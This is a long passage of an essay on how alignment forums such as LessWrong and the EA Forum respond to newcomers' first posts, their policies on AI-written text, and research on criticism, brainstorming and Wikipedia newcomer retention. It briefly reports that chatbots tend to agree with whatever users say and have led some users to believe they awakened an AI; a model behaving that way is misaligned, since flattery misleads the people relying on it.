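Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 while setting up a training program called Refine that the Alignment Forum gave little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. Most feedback came from asking other researchers directly, and newcomers usually don't know any. His account casts doubt on an assumption behind the arguments both for and against harsh critique, which is that somebody criticises the newcomer.

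Shimi gave no figures, and he had a program to promote. But if he was right, many newcomers never received blunt or harsh criticism. LessWrong, where the Alignment Forum sends newcomers for feedback, has since changed how it handles first posts, mostly because it receives many more of them.

### What happens to a first post

Until 2023, LessWrong moderators approved any first post that was at least earnest or reasonably well written, even if they thought it was bad, according to *LW moderation* (2023). They often approved a post and then downvoted it, but feared this wouldn't work once many more people arrived. *LW moderation* argues that the right standard depends on how many newcomers there are, so LessWrong might have published a proposal in 2022 and rejected the same one two years later even if nobody had changed their mind about the idea.

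Suppose the engineer with the approval panel submits the idea to LessWrong today. A program first scores the text for signs that an AI wrote it, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high. If the engineer's post passes, a moderator reads it before anyone else can. One moderator said in 2025 that they try to spend "a few minutes on a new user." Moderators hold a first post to a higher standard than later ones, although a draft of LessWrong's guide for new users says that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

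A moderator who rejects the post ticks one or more boxes, and the engineer receives a prepared explanation for each. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists seven of these explanations from 2023. They cover beginner-level writing about AI, ignoring earlier discussion, missing "rationality basics" (such as putting numbers on uncertainty), an unclear introduction, muddled reasoning, gratuitous offensiveness (the full explanation is "Yo, c'mon"), and off-topic copies of blog posts.

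Few of these would tell the engineer what is wrong with the panel idea. The one about muddled reasoning comes closest, but it covers strange premises, conclusions that don't follow and failure to answer basic arguments, so the engineer would have to guess which problem the moderator meant. LessWrong said in 2023 that moderators often wrote a more specific message as well, or instead. Such messages could contain a real critique, but nobody has published how often moderators still write them.

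One notice to a person who had submitted an essay about AI said that LessWrong receives many such essays every day and that "we don't have time to review them all thoroughly." It recommended trying again with a short piece focused on the strongest argument. This is civil and fairly useful advice on writing, but it could go to almost anyone. Some notices are shorter. The one attached to *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity* mentions the high bar for new users, adds "LLM-generated content" (text produced by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots), and links to a full explanation.

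The engineer can object by messaging the moderators, commenting in an open thread or writing a post about the site's moderation. A sample from LessWrong's public log of rejected submissions, from about mid-2024, includes a question about which books to take to a desert island, a plan for an AI safety job board, a physics hypothesis developed with an AI, and a claim that alignment is logically impossible. Even a complete count of rejections would therefore overstate the number of rejected alignment proposals.

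If the moderator approves the post, other users can vote and comment on it. Moderators sometimes approve a post they are unsure about and rely on automatic limits on how often an account can post. In 2023, LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* suggested a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week for all users, apparently with looser limits for people who got upvotes. The team was still discussing the idea, and current limits may differ. Such a limit would make builder-breaker very slow. If three readers each described a different failure mode on the same afternoon, the engineer would need three days to answer them separately.

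According to the 2023 announcement, newcomers should be less afraid to submit because the worst outcome was now quick feedback from the moderators instead of downvotes from many people. That is a fair point about embarrassment, but a newcomer whom the moderators reject also misses out on readers who might have explained the problem.

### The flood of AI-written posts

By late March 2025, LessWrong was getting four or five posts a day that moderators believed an AI had written, and it adopted a policy on them. Users could use AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least one minute per 50 words. LessWrong later added a note to the same page barring first-time writers from using any AI text.

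In *Raemon's Shortform*, a running series of notes, the LessWrong moderator Raemon described, apparently around mid-2025, a new kind of submission in which people presented themselves as case studies of discovering an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. He first estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day submitted such material, but after looking at a colleague's table he corrected the average to about 8, up from below 1 in the past. Another user spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to post this kind of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

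Raemon also said that moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60. He felt that they rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, as AI "slop," but warned that he might be mixing up different groups or counting days when work had piled up. At 3 minutes each, 30 users take an hour and a half. Writing each of them a reasoned reply, at 20 minutes per reply, would take 10 hours a day.

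He asked for a standard post that would talk these users out of their delusion, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* was an attempt to write one. It's a stock reply like those on AISafety.info.

About eight months after his first note, Raemon reported fewer of these and more submissions that looked like real research. A typical writer had spent months running machine learning experiments with ChatGPT, admitted to not being an expert, and claimed to have tried in good faith to check the results. The posts sounded plausible but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate. An honest newcomer with a degree in another subject could easily write a similar-looking post.

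One commenter thought LessWrong had deliberately accepted weaker work from learners because feedback motivates and teaches them, a benefit that feedback on a chatbot's essay doesn't have. If AI text becomes as good as a student's, a single quality standard can't admit the student's work while keeping out the AI text. The commenter suggested a separate channel with lower standards for student contributions.

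### The 2026 policies

By March 18, 2026, LessWrong had replaced most of its 2025 rules on AI writing. Users must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block, including AI text that a person later edited. The rule doesn't cover light AI editing, computer code, or facts and arguments that a writer found with an AI's help and put in their own words. In August 2026, the 2025 page still directed readers to this version as the latest.

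The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it "really sucks" to learn that the author neither wrote the sentence nor agrees with it. This matters for alignment proposals because a builder has to know what a proposal means before they can repair it. Raemon, who disagreed with some of the policy, cared more that posting a statement implies it is worth other people's time.

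Moderators also admit in the new policy that they had enforced the old one "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users." They now apply automatic rejection to everyone and said they would lower the score that triggers it. But experienced users can still get a quick answer about doubtful cases. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said AI had helped him substantially with several popular posts, including his guide for newcomers, and worried that he would have to label them all. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them.

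The rule for newcomers is less clear. Under the 2026 policy, a new user's post made up mostly of labelled AI text is "pretty unlikely" to get approval, but under the 2025 page, which is still online, first-time writers can't use any AI text. Newcomers are probably safest writing every word themselves.

The EA Forum (2026), an effective altruism site where some newcomers also post alignment ideas, has a gentler policy. It used to ask authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed unnecessarily, and others posted low-effort AI text that they claimed to have edited substantially. Version 2 of the policy, dated July 3, 2026, relies instead on the detection program Pangram. The site automatically gives each post either no label or one of three, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written," and authors who disagree can contact the moderators. The forum prefers to let readers decide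 what to read, though it may make poor posts less visible.

This probably gets more newcomers published, but people may not read their posts. After the labels appeared, a regular reader complained about long posts by brand-new users that had only one upvote each. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but had found most of these posts to be entirely AI-generated and a waste of time. Newcomers who write their own posts may get no reply because of what other people submitted that day.

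### What rejected users complain about

*Issue with AI alignment*, the 2023 post that suggested life itself as a starting point, appeared on the EA Forum after LessWrong had turned down a submission from the same writer. The writer tried the EA Forum because a personal blog wouldn't bring any feedback. They say in the post that anyone who calls them a "nut job" is doing them a favour, as long as the person explains why in terms they can understand. They would have accepted a harsher reply than the one they got if it had come with reasons.

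Other complaints are about the rules on writing with AI. A non-native English speaker who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, a test of English, commented on LessWrong's 2025 policy that their ideas were "100% my own" but that they needed a chatbot to check their grammar and technical terms. The moderators were sympathetic but refused to make an exception, because they would have to investigate each case and already had too much to read. They ruled out exceptions for disabilities for the same reason. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the complaint and suggested risking a few grammar mistakes or asking a person to check the draft.

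A third user compared two comments they had posted in the same discussion. The one they wrote with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had 13 upvotes, and the one they wrote alone had 1. A moderator preferred the one written alone and said the other might have earned a warning. The user was therefore learning from readers' votes to do something the moderators wanted to discourage.

Detectors can also flag human writing by mistake. If, to use invented numbers, LessWrong received 8 human-written first posts a day and its detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of them, about five newcomers a month would be told that their writing looked machine-generated. The notice invites them to convince the moderators that they are real people, which is unlikely to encourage them.

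A 2025 LessWrong notice comes close to telling people to stop proposing ideas. It warned that chatbots tend to agree with whatever a user says, and told people who had developed their ideas in long conversations with one that "you are most likely not going to get approved on LessWrong on those topics." The warning about chatbots is sound, and a person with a delusion may need to hear it. But the notice goes further than rejecting one post, because it predicts that the person's future posts on the subject will probably be rejected too.

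### Threads for basic questions

Newcomers can avoid much of this by starting in an open thread. In 2023, LessWrong said it had two monthly open threads, one general and one for AI. The general thread later became seasonal, and *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* invited newcomers to introduce themselves and say what they hoped to get from the site.

In a rejection notice, LessWrong tells people that they can post questions in "the latest AI Questions Open Thread," but this is prewritten text that could stay in use after the thread has gone inactive. A newcomer who follows that advice and finds only an old discussion may reasonably conclude that nobody wants the question.

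The EA Forum's *New start here* says a newcomer's first interaction "probably shouldn't be a post" and recommends an introductory essay, a handbook or course, and a weekly email of good posts. An older EA Forum guide suggested short informal posts for ideas so strange or uncertain that the writer wasn't sure whether to post them. This format is quite close to what a first alignment proposal needs, although nobody is obliged to reply.

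Some people now get their first criticism from an AI. One person commenting on LessWrong's 2025 policy asked a model what an alignment researcher might think of a draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished." The commenter wanted the site to provide a standard prompt for this, because badly written posts weren't going to get feedback anyway. A standard prompt could work if it asks for objections, but a user who only asks for an opinion may get the agreement that LessWrong's notice warns about.

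### How often each response happens

No forum has published a count of how often newcomers first get a reasoned critique, a form letter, a downvote or no reply. The available evidence is mostly moderators' impressions of their moderation queues.

| First response | Where a newcomer is likely to get it | Published evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Form letter | LessWrong, before publication | Raemon's impression that moderators reject over half of new users, probably over three quarters, for AI text |
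| Downvote | Either site, after publication | No count, though LessWrong moderators called it common for weak first posts before 2023 |
| Silence | Either site, after publication | No count, only complaints |
| Argued critique | Comments, or a moderator's personal message | No count |

If Raemon's higher figure is right, about 22 of the 30 new users on a typical morning are rejected for AI-generated text. That leaves at most 8 who can receive a public critique, and fewer if moderators reject posts for other reasons or nobody comments. A form letter is therefore probably the most common first response on LessWrong today. It usually can't give newcomers the early, specific objection that Wentworth wants them to hear, but it also rarely contains the contempt that opponents of harsh critique worry about.

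These figures cover new users writing on every subject, many of whom report that a chatbot has awakened. Someone who writes a careful alignment proposal without AI help has better odds, but nobody knows how much better. A researcher could partly answer this from LessWrong's public log by taking a month of first submissions about alignment, sorting the rejections by reason, and counting how many of the published posts received a comment that engaged with the idea.

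## Experiments on criticism and the generation of ideas

Counting the replies newcomers receive on forums would not show whether those replies make them produce fewer ideas. Psychologists have tested related questions since the 1950s, largely because of Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming. Osborn thought criticism ruined brainstorming. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* quotes his remark that creativity is "so delicate a flower that praise tends to make it bloom." He wanted groups to produce as many ideas as they could, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing.

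Many companies adopted the rule against criticism. At the design firm IDEO, facilitators have rung a bell when somebody criticized a colleague's idea, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use*. Builder-breaker, by contrast, encourages criticism. If Osborn was right, a critic who replies within the hour is reducing the number of ideas the field produces.

### Fear of judgment

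Osborn claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compare, say, four people who brainstorm together with four who work separately. They merge the separate lists and count each repeated idea once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, people working alone produced more ideas, and in the original 1958 test they produced nearly twice as many. The other four experiments, which all used pairs, found no difference.

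One possible explanation is evaluation apprehension, or holding back ideas for fear of what others will think. Osborn's rule stops people from voicing criticism, but everyone knows that others can still think it. Group members may also leave the work to others (free riding), or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

The earlier evidence on apprehension was contradictory. In 1969, Collaros and Anderson told the members of some groups that everyone else in their group had done this before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and groups that heard nothing about experts produced the most. People who thought experts were present also said they felt more inhibited. A newcomer on a forum full of specialists seems to be in a similar position, and may hold back before anyone has criticised anything. But Diehl and Stroebe pointed out that people surrounded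 by experts might think the group could manage without them. The graduate student who expected somebody better known to write a better reply to Yudkowsky had a similar reason for keeping quiet. In 1980, however, Maginn and Harris told people working alone that three judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and found no effect.

Diehl and Stroebe ran their own version with 36 male psychology students, who worked alone for 15 minutes on each of two topics. A third of the students heard that judges behind a mirror would rate their ideas for quality and originality. Another third heard that psychology classes would watch a video of them. The rest had only a microphone. Without an audience, the students averaged about 47 ideas per topic. With either kind of audience they averaged about 26, a drop of around 45 percent.

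Diehl and Stroebe expected students with an audience to hold back ideas only on touchy subjects, such as how to reduce the number of foreign workers in Germany, but the students also held back when the topic was improving television programmes. Those with an audience didn't report feeling less at ease than those without one. So a newcomer who says that public replies don't bother them may still be holding back.

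Diehl and Stroebe varied only whether these students expected to be judged. None of the students received a verdict, and the researchers counted the ideas without rating them, so students who expected judgment may have withheld only their bad ideas. In an earlier experiment in the same series, with 48 school students, sets of four people who had more ideas also had more good ones (a correlation of 0.82), but that experiment didn't vary fear of judgment.

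Suppose 1 idea in 10 is good. If students censor themselves at random, they lose about 2 of their nearly 5 good ideas when the total drops from 47 to 26. If they can tell which ideas are bad, they lose none of the good ones. Newcomers to alignment probably can't tell good ideas from bad very well, given Nanda's warning that novices become confident in their research ideas too early.

With another 64 students, Diehl and Stroebe found that fear of judgment mattered only when people expected to be assessed personally. Sets of four students who worked alone and expected to be compared as individuals averaged 102 ideas without judges and 66 with them. Sets who thought only their pooled total would count averaged 82 without judges and 78 with them. Each average comes from two sets of students, so the exact numbers are unreliable. A forum post under one person's name resembles the personal assessment,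 so newcomers might feel safer writing a joint post with a local study group.

In their final experiment, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 students how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms and could speak only when lights showed that nobody else in their set of four was talking. These sets produced about 46 ideas each, even when the students couldn't hear each other and so had no reason to fear each other's opinion. Sets that could ignore the lights produced about 103, and ordinary groups around a table produced 56. Most of the loss in groups therefore came from waiting to speak, which is called production blocking. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a later review of three decades of research, also treats production blocking as a major cause.

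The brainstorming literature is sometimes cited as showing that fear of criticism halves a group's output, but it does not show this. The largest cause of lost ideas in the laboratory was having to wait for others to stop talking. That cause mostly disappears on a forum, where people can type at any time, apart from posting limits, but an audience still judges individuals by name.

### Permission to criticise

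Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought Osborn's rule might hold people back because they have to keep checking whether a remark counts as criticism. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this with 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris. Each group of five students, one of whom only wrote down the ideas, had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce local traffic congestion.

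Some groups were told only to find as many good solutions as they could. Others were also told that freewheeling was welcome and not to criticise anyone's ideas. A third set received the same encouragement to freewheel, but with advice to "debate and even criticize each other's ideas."

| Average ideas per group | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
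| United States | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| France | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Both countries | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

In both countries, debate groups produced more ideas than groups with no further instructions. They also produced about 9 percent more than the groups with Osborn's rule, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The case for preferring debate to Osborn's rule depends on a different score, for which Nemeth and colleagues asked everyone afterwards for any new ideas and any they had kept to themselves, then added these to a quarter of the group's total. Debaters averaged 7.4 on this score and people under Osborn's rule averaged 6.9, a statistically significant difference. But the analysis treated members of the same group as separate cases even though they shared most of their score, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

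Popular accounts have greatly exaggerated the finding. Overcoming Bias' *Ideals Can Conflict* quotes one that called the debaters "the most creative by far" and credited them with seven additional ideas after the session, compared with three for everyone else. In the working paper, American debaters averaged 2.1 additional ideas each, compared with 1.7 for people under Osborn's rule and 0.9 for people given no further instructions. French debaters averaged slightly fewer than the other French students. The study supports the weaker claim that encouraging people to criticise each other did not detectably reduce the number of ideas.

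Nemeth and colleagues varied the groups' instructions rather than the replies to ideas, and they didn't report how much criticism the groups exchanged or how polite it was. They also didn't rate the ideas. Everyone in a debate group knew that the experimenter had asked for criticism, which Nemeth and colleagues suggest makes it a contribution to the group rather than a personal affront. The engineer with the approval panel isn't told before the first comment that anyone has asked for criticism. Still, LessWrong authors who label their posts "nitpicking welcome" would be giving readers much the same instruction.

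Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (*Cooperative Criticism*, 2021) suspected that the effect of criticism depends on whether people think they are on the same side. They ran 100 brainstorming sessions about MIT's plan to expand into Kendall Square, a neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with more than 400 local residents, workers, students and university staff. Many cared about the outcome because the plans affected housing and commercial development. About half the groups were warned not to criticise, and the rest were told to feel free to (Walsh, *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*).

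The researchers also varied how competitive the sessions were. Cooperative groups only had to produce ideas, while competitive groups also had to agree on one idea to highlight at the end, which put members' suggestions in competition. In the cooperative groups, permission to criticise led to 16 percent more ideas, and outside raters judged the ideas 17 percent more creative. In the competitive groups, it led to 16 percent fewer ideas, which raters judged 23 percent less creative. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, transcripts of the sessions linked criticism to conflict only in the competitive groups.

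Mild competition was enough to make criticism harmful. The competitive groups sat together for 20 minutes and had only to choose a favourite. Newcomers on LessWrong compete for readers and upvotes, and some also hope for a grant or a place in a training program, so their situation is probably more competitive.

People in the cooperative groups may have criticised more kindly, so Curhan and colleagues ran a laboratory study that kept the criticism the same. Participants imagined belonging to a union in a pay dispute in which the union and the company disagreed about whether profits would rise. Some imagined brainstorming with another union member, and others with a manager. The researchers then looked for one creative solution, a contract that tied the raise to profits, such as 9 percent if they went up and 3 percent if they went down.

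Criticism from the other union member roughly doubled the chance that a participant would propose this kind of contract, while criticism from the manager somewhat reduced it. The wording and verdict were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whose side the critic seemed to be on. This second study is a useful check on the first, but the same team ran both, and independent replications are hard to find.

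Curhan advises people who run brainstorming sessions to remind everyone that they are on the same team, as long as that's credible. It often is in alignment, because the newcomer and the critic both want advanced AI to go well. A critic might write, "I'd like this to work too, but I think you'd be training the system to persuade the panel." The first clause takes a few seconds to write and doesn't soften the verdict.

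*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* tested groups that held discussions in writing, a setting closer to a forum. Each group included a planted member who typed either supportive or critical comments. Some groups worked anonymously and others under their own names. Anonymous groups with a critic produced the largest number of original solutions and of comments, while named groups with a supporter were the most satisfied. The average quality of a solution was the same in every condition.

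In that result, the happiest groups weren't the most productive, so members' satisfaction may be a poor way to judge a forum. The result also suggests that critics do less harm when nobody knows whose idea they are attacking. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher found in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* that anonymous members were more critical and probing, and also more likely to build on other people's ideas. This is fairly close to the behavior builder-breaker needs. But some newcomers post to earn a reputation, which an anonymous thread can't give them.

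### Criticism of the work and criticism of the person

None of these experiments tested contempt, but Robert Baron came closer in *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988). He gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive criticism was specific and considerate, and didn't blame a poor result on the student's own failings. The destructive criticism lacked these qualities. For example, it included statements that the whole thing needed fixing and that the student didn't seem to have tried. Students who received destructive criticism felt more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

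Baron then gave another 106 undergraduates constructive criticism, destructive criticism or no feedback on an initial task. On two further tasks, those who had received destructive criticism set lower goals and had less confidence in their ability than either of the other groups. At least on these measures, giving students no feedback was better than criticizing them destructively.

Baron's study is the best experimental support for the claim that harsh critique discourages people from trying, but he measured goals and confidence, not ideas. He also changed several things at once. The destructive criticism was vaguer as well as ruder, so his comparison can't separate the harm done by tone from the harm done by missing reasons. Nobody in the study received criticism quite like "Anyone who'd done the reading would know you're training it to persuade the panel", which is rude but specific.

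In a third study, Baron asked 108 employees of a large food-processing company to rate 14 possible causes of conflict at work. They rated poor use of criticism above competition for resources and disputes over who was in charge of what. In *When Feedback Crosses the Line*, Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 402 full-time employees in the United States and linked destructive criticism to lasting emotional harm, worse performance and more people leaving their jobs. Their definition included public shaming and judgment without guidance. But these were employees' own accounts, and someone who has left a job on bad terms may remember the criticism as worse than it was.

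In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi offered an explanation for why some feedback hurts. They combined the results of controlled studies that compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. According to an evidence review by CEBMa, an organisation that promotes evidence-based management, the paper covered 131 studies and 12,652 participants and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66 percent of people who received none.

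The effects of feedback vary widely. The management book *Performance Management* reports that feedback lowered performance in 38 percent of the 607 cases that Kluger and DeNisi examined. This doesn't mean that it harmed 38 percent of people, and some of those negative results were probably small or due to chance. Even so, a critic can't assume that feedback will help.

Kluger and DeNisi theorize that feedback changes what people pay attention to, which might be how to do the task, how hard to try, or what the result implies about themselves. The closer their attention moves to the self, the less the feedback helps, because a person who is wondering whether they're stupid has less attention left for the problem.

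Feedback can be about the work (task-directed) or about the person (self-directed). "You'd be training the system to persuade the panel" gives the engineer something to fix. "You clearly haven't read anything" can lead the engineer to think about their standing. A reply can be entirely negative and still be task-directed, so blunt feedback and harsh critique may have different effects even when the verdict is the same. Praise can also be self-directed, and if the theory is right, "You're obviously brilliant, but this fails" could distract the engineer too.

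Kluger and DeNisi concluded that feedback is likely to help a great deal when the task is familiar and the feedback supports learning without directing attention to the self (reproduced in Anthony, 2019). Critics can write feedback that meets the second condition, but alignment is unlikely to be familiar to a newcomer. Kluger and DeNisi also studied performance on many kinds of task rather than idea generation specifically, and they admitted that the role of the task was still poorly understood.

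### Who the critic is

In 2020, Yeun Joon Kim and Junha Kim published two studies of whether the effect of negative feedback on the recipient's creativity depends on who gives it. Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) describes a field study of 225 people in creative jobs at a Korean health food company, and a laboratory experiment in which 365 undergraduates played supervisors, subordinates or peers. *Is Negative Feedback Good or Bad for Recipient Creativity?*, a conference abstract of the research by Park and Kim (2018), reports that negative feedback from subordinates made supervisors more creative, while negative feedback from a supervisor or a peer made people less creative.

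Kim and Kim's explanation resembles Kluger and DeNisi's. Criticism from peers drew recipients' attention to themselves, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. The summary advises supervisors to save negative feedback until a creative task is finished, and peers to compare a person's work with that person's earlier work instead of a colleague's.

Newcomers usually get criticism from established researchers or other newcomers, the two sources whose criticism did harm. Criticism helped only people in the position of an established researcher hearing it from a newcomer. This is another reason to follow Schneier's advice to break before designing. If a forum invited newcomers to find flaws in well-known researchers' plans, the researchers might produce better plans, and the newcomers would get practice without exposing ideas of their own.

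Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance* describes an experiment in which people who received negative feedback did better than people who received praise. Those who got it from a more credible source also set higher goals and did better than those who got it from a less credible one. A well-known alignment researcher is both highly credible and, to someone who wants a career in the field, rather like a supervisor, so these two findings suggest opposite effects from the same critic. Both may be right, because people can try harder without being more creative. A credible critic could persuade the engineer to spend twice as long on the panel idea and also make them less willing to consider a strange alternative.

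Few experiments have separated public from private criticism. Tower (1999), in *Reactions to Negative Feedback*, included both and found that several factors influenced whether people chose more challenging tasks afterwards, but the predicted changes in their confidence weren't statistically significant. Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, in which the audience never gave an opinion, is still the stronger evidence on audiences.

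### One idea and a well-known critic

A student who hears that a new bus lane won't reduce traffic can suggest a toll a few seconds later, but the engineer may have spent six months on the panel idea and have nothing else ready. Criticism of someone's only idea probably feels closer to criticism of the person, even if the critic sticks to the work. On Kluger and DeNisi's theory, the same criticism would therefore harm the engineer more than the student, but none of these experiments tested people who were attached to the idea being criticized. Wentworth's advice to have a second or third approach ready might help for this reason, besides the one he gives.

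Remarks about the person are the easiest part of a harsh critique to drop, because removing them loses no technical content. Baron's results and Kluger and DeNisi's theory both suggest that such remarks do harm. None of the evidence in favour of criticism depends on contempt, since Nemeth's debaters and Curhan's cooperative groups were allowed to criticise ideas but were not told to insult each other.

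These experiments give less support to Wentworth and others who want newcomers to hear a verdict early. The advice to withhold criticism until a creative task is finished seems to conflict with theirs, but Kim and Kim varied who gave the feedback, not when. It's also unclear when an alignment proposal is finished. If a complete sketch counts as finished, a critic could follow both sets of advice.

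The participants also couldn't quit, which is the response to criticism that most worries opponents of harsh critique. Many of Diehl and Stroebe's students took part to meet a course requirement, and they had to stay until the session ended. A discouraged participant might offer 26 ideas instead of 47, but someone on a forum can stop posting altogether. A 20-minute experiment can't measure that loss or show whether people get used to harsh replies after a year.

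The brainstorming experiments could also miss the main benefit that defenders of builder-breaker expect, a better next version of the same idea. Nemeth and colleagues counted separate ideas, so a group that spent its 20 minutes turning one bad traffic plan into a good one would have scored far below a group that listed 20 bad ones.

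## First rejections and newcomer retention in other open communities

Unlike the students in brainstorming experiments, Wikipedia's volunteers can leave whenever they like. The site keeps a public record of almost every edit, so researchers can find newcomers whose early work was rejected and count how many came back. They have made similar counts for Stack Overflow (a question site for programmers), open-source software projects, news sites and companies that ask the public for ideas. The companies are the closest match to alignment because only they collect proposals, but Wikipedia has the most detailed evidence.

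These counts are hard to interpret because weak contributors get more rejections and may also be more likely to leave for other reasons. Suppose 500 careful and 500 careless newcomers join a site, and reviewers reject 10 percent of the careful ones and 60 percent of the careless ones. Suppose also that rejection doesn't affect who stays, and that 40 percent of the careful newcomers and 10 percent of the careless ones stay either way. About 14 percent of the rejected newcomers will stay, compared with about 31 percent of the accepted ones, so rejection would appear to halve retention even though it had no effect.

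### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors usually reject a change by reverting it, which means undoing it completely. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 unreverted ones, each by a different registered editor. It excluded vandalism and edits that people had reverted themselves. An editor "survived" if they were still editing at least eight weeks later.

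The odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving) were roughly half as high for editors who had been reverted. At that rate, an editor with a 50 percent chance of staying would have about a 34 percent chance after a revert. People who had been on the site for over a year returned to their usual activity within two weeks, but those in their first month took more than four weeks.

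Editors were also less likely to stay if the person who reverted them had been on Wikipedia for a long time, and more likely to stay if that person was anonymous. This resembles Kim and Kim's finding that the effect of negative feedback depends on who gives it. But Halfaker and his co-authors offer another explanation, that experienced editors may be better at spotting unconstructive people and chasing them away. If so, this result has the same confound as before, because the editors they reverted were less constructive to begin with.

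The same study also gives some support to blunt feedback, because people who kept editing after a revert did better work. Their chance of another revert fell by about 4 percentage points, from an underlying rate of about 11 percent, and the words they added lasted longer. The gain was large enough that the average reverted editor contributed more lasting text per day than before, even counting those who had left. The researchers concluded that reverting was good for Wikipedia overall, though newcomers needed more support.

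Some of the improvement may have come from caution. After a revert, editors changed fewer words at a time and were less willing to remove text that had survived many earlier revisions. The researchers argue that caution can't explain the whole gain, because the total amount of lasting text went up. Some editors may also have been reverted during an unusually bad week, perhaps in the middle of an argument, and would have improved anyway.

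"Quality" here means that other editors left the work alone. This is a reasonable measure for an encyclopedia, where most editors can recognise a badly sourced sentence. In alignment, a newcomer whose proposals attract fewer objections may have learned to think better, or may have learned what the critics like. The second possibility was Kulveit's worry about the imaginary Yudkowsky.

### Newcomers who meant well

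The 2011 study didn't control for how good the contributors were. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tried to. The researchers randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five raters read the newcomers' first editing sessions, without seeing the dates, and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who tried but weren't productive, and people who made valuable contributions.

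The raters often disagreed about which group a newcomer belonged in, so the researchers merged the first two groups into "undesirable" and the last two into "desirable". With two groups, about 94 percent of individual ratings matched the raters' collective rating. The researchers counted a newcomer as surviving if they made another edit between two and six months after their first session.

The researchers ran the same analysis on 100,000 newcomers of every kind and on 1,708 desirable ones. Their coefficients convert to these changes in the odds of surviving:

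| What happened in the first session | All newcomers | Desirable newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reverted an edit | 49% lower | 39% lower |
| Somebody deleted the page they had worked on | 77% lower | 55% lower |

The effect of rejection was smaller in the second column, especially for deletions, but most of it remained, so vandals who get rejected and don't come back can't fully explain it. This is the best evidence from Wikipedia that rejection itself drives away people worth keeping. It isn't conclusive, because "desirable" covers both excellent newcomers and well-meaning ones who weren't managing to help, and those who weren't helping probably got more reverts and may have been more likely to give up anyway.

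Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers to Wikipedia who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, while the share who kept editing fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent. The raters found no matching fall in newcomers' quality during that year. The researchers argue that rejection helped cause the decline in Wikipedia's active editors, which began in 2007.

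Reverts alone can't explain most of that drop, though. About 12 more of every 100 desirable newcomers had an edit reverted than a year earlier. At the 2006 survival rate, about 3 of those 12 would have survived. Even if reverts drove out all 12, they would explain only 3 of the 14 survivors that Wikipedia lost per 100 newcomers. Deleted pages would explain some more of the drop, but the researchers' analysis also found that survival fell over time for reasons unrelated to rejection.

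### Rejection without a conversation

Wikipedia's customs allow for something like builder-breaker. An editor makes a bold change, someone else reverts it, and the first editor opens a discussion on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues measured how often reverters replied when newcomers opened these discussions. In 2010, editors who reverted by hand replied 56 percent of the time. Those who used Huggle, a program for judging and reverting edits as fast as possible, replied 7 percent of the time. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with the fully automatic program that had reverted them, which couldn't answer.

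Desirable newcomers who were reverted with one of these tools were much less likely to keep editing than those reverted by hand. The extra reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 3 to 99 percent, and Huggle users may also have handled the worst edits. Still, newcomers who can't get an answer can't learn what to fix. The raters had the impression that most rejections of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings about Wikipedia's norms, which somebody could have explained.

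By mid-2008, three quarters of new Wikipedia users got their first message from an automated tool, much as many people who submit to LessWrong now first receive a form letter. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with rewording Wikipedia's stock messages to new editors whose work had been rejected. The approach that worked best depended on why people had joined. The same may be true of stock replies in alignment, since the engineer with the approval panel and someone who thinks a chatbot has awakened probably need different letters.

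### A friendlier welcome

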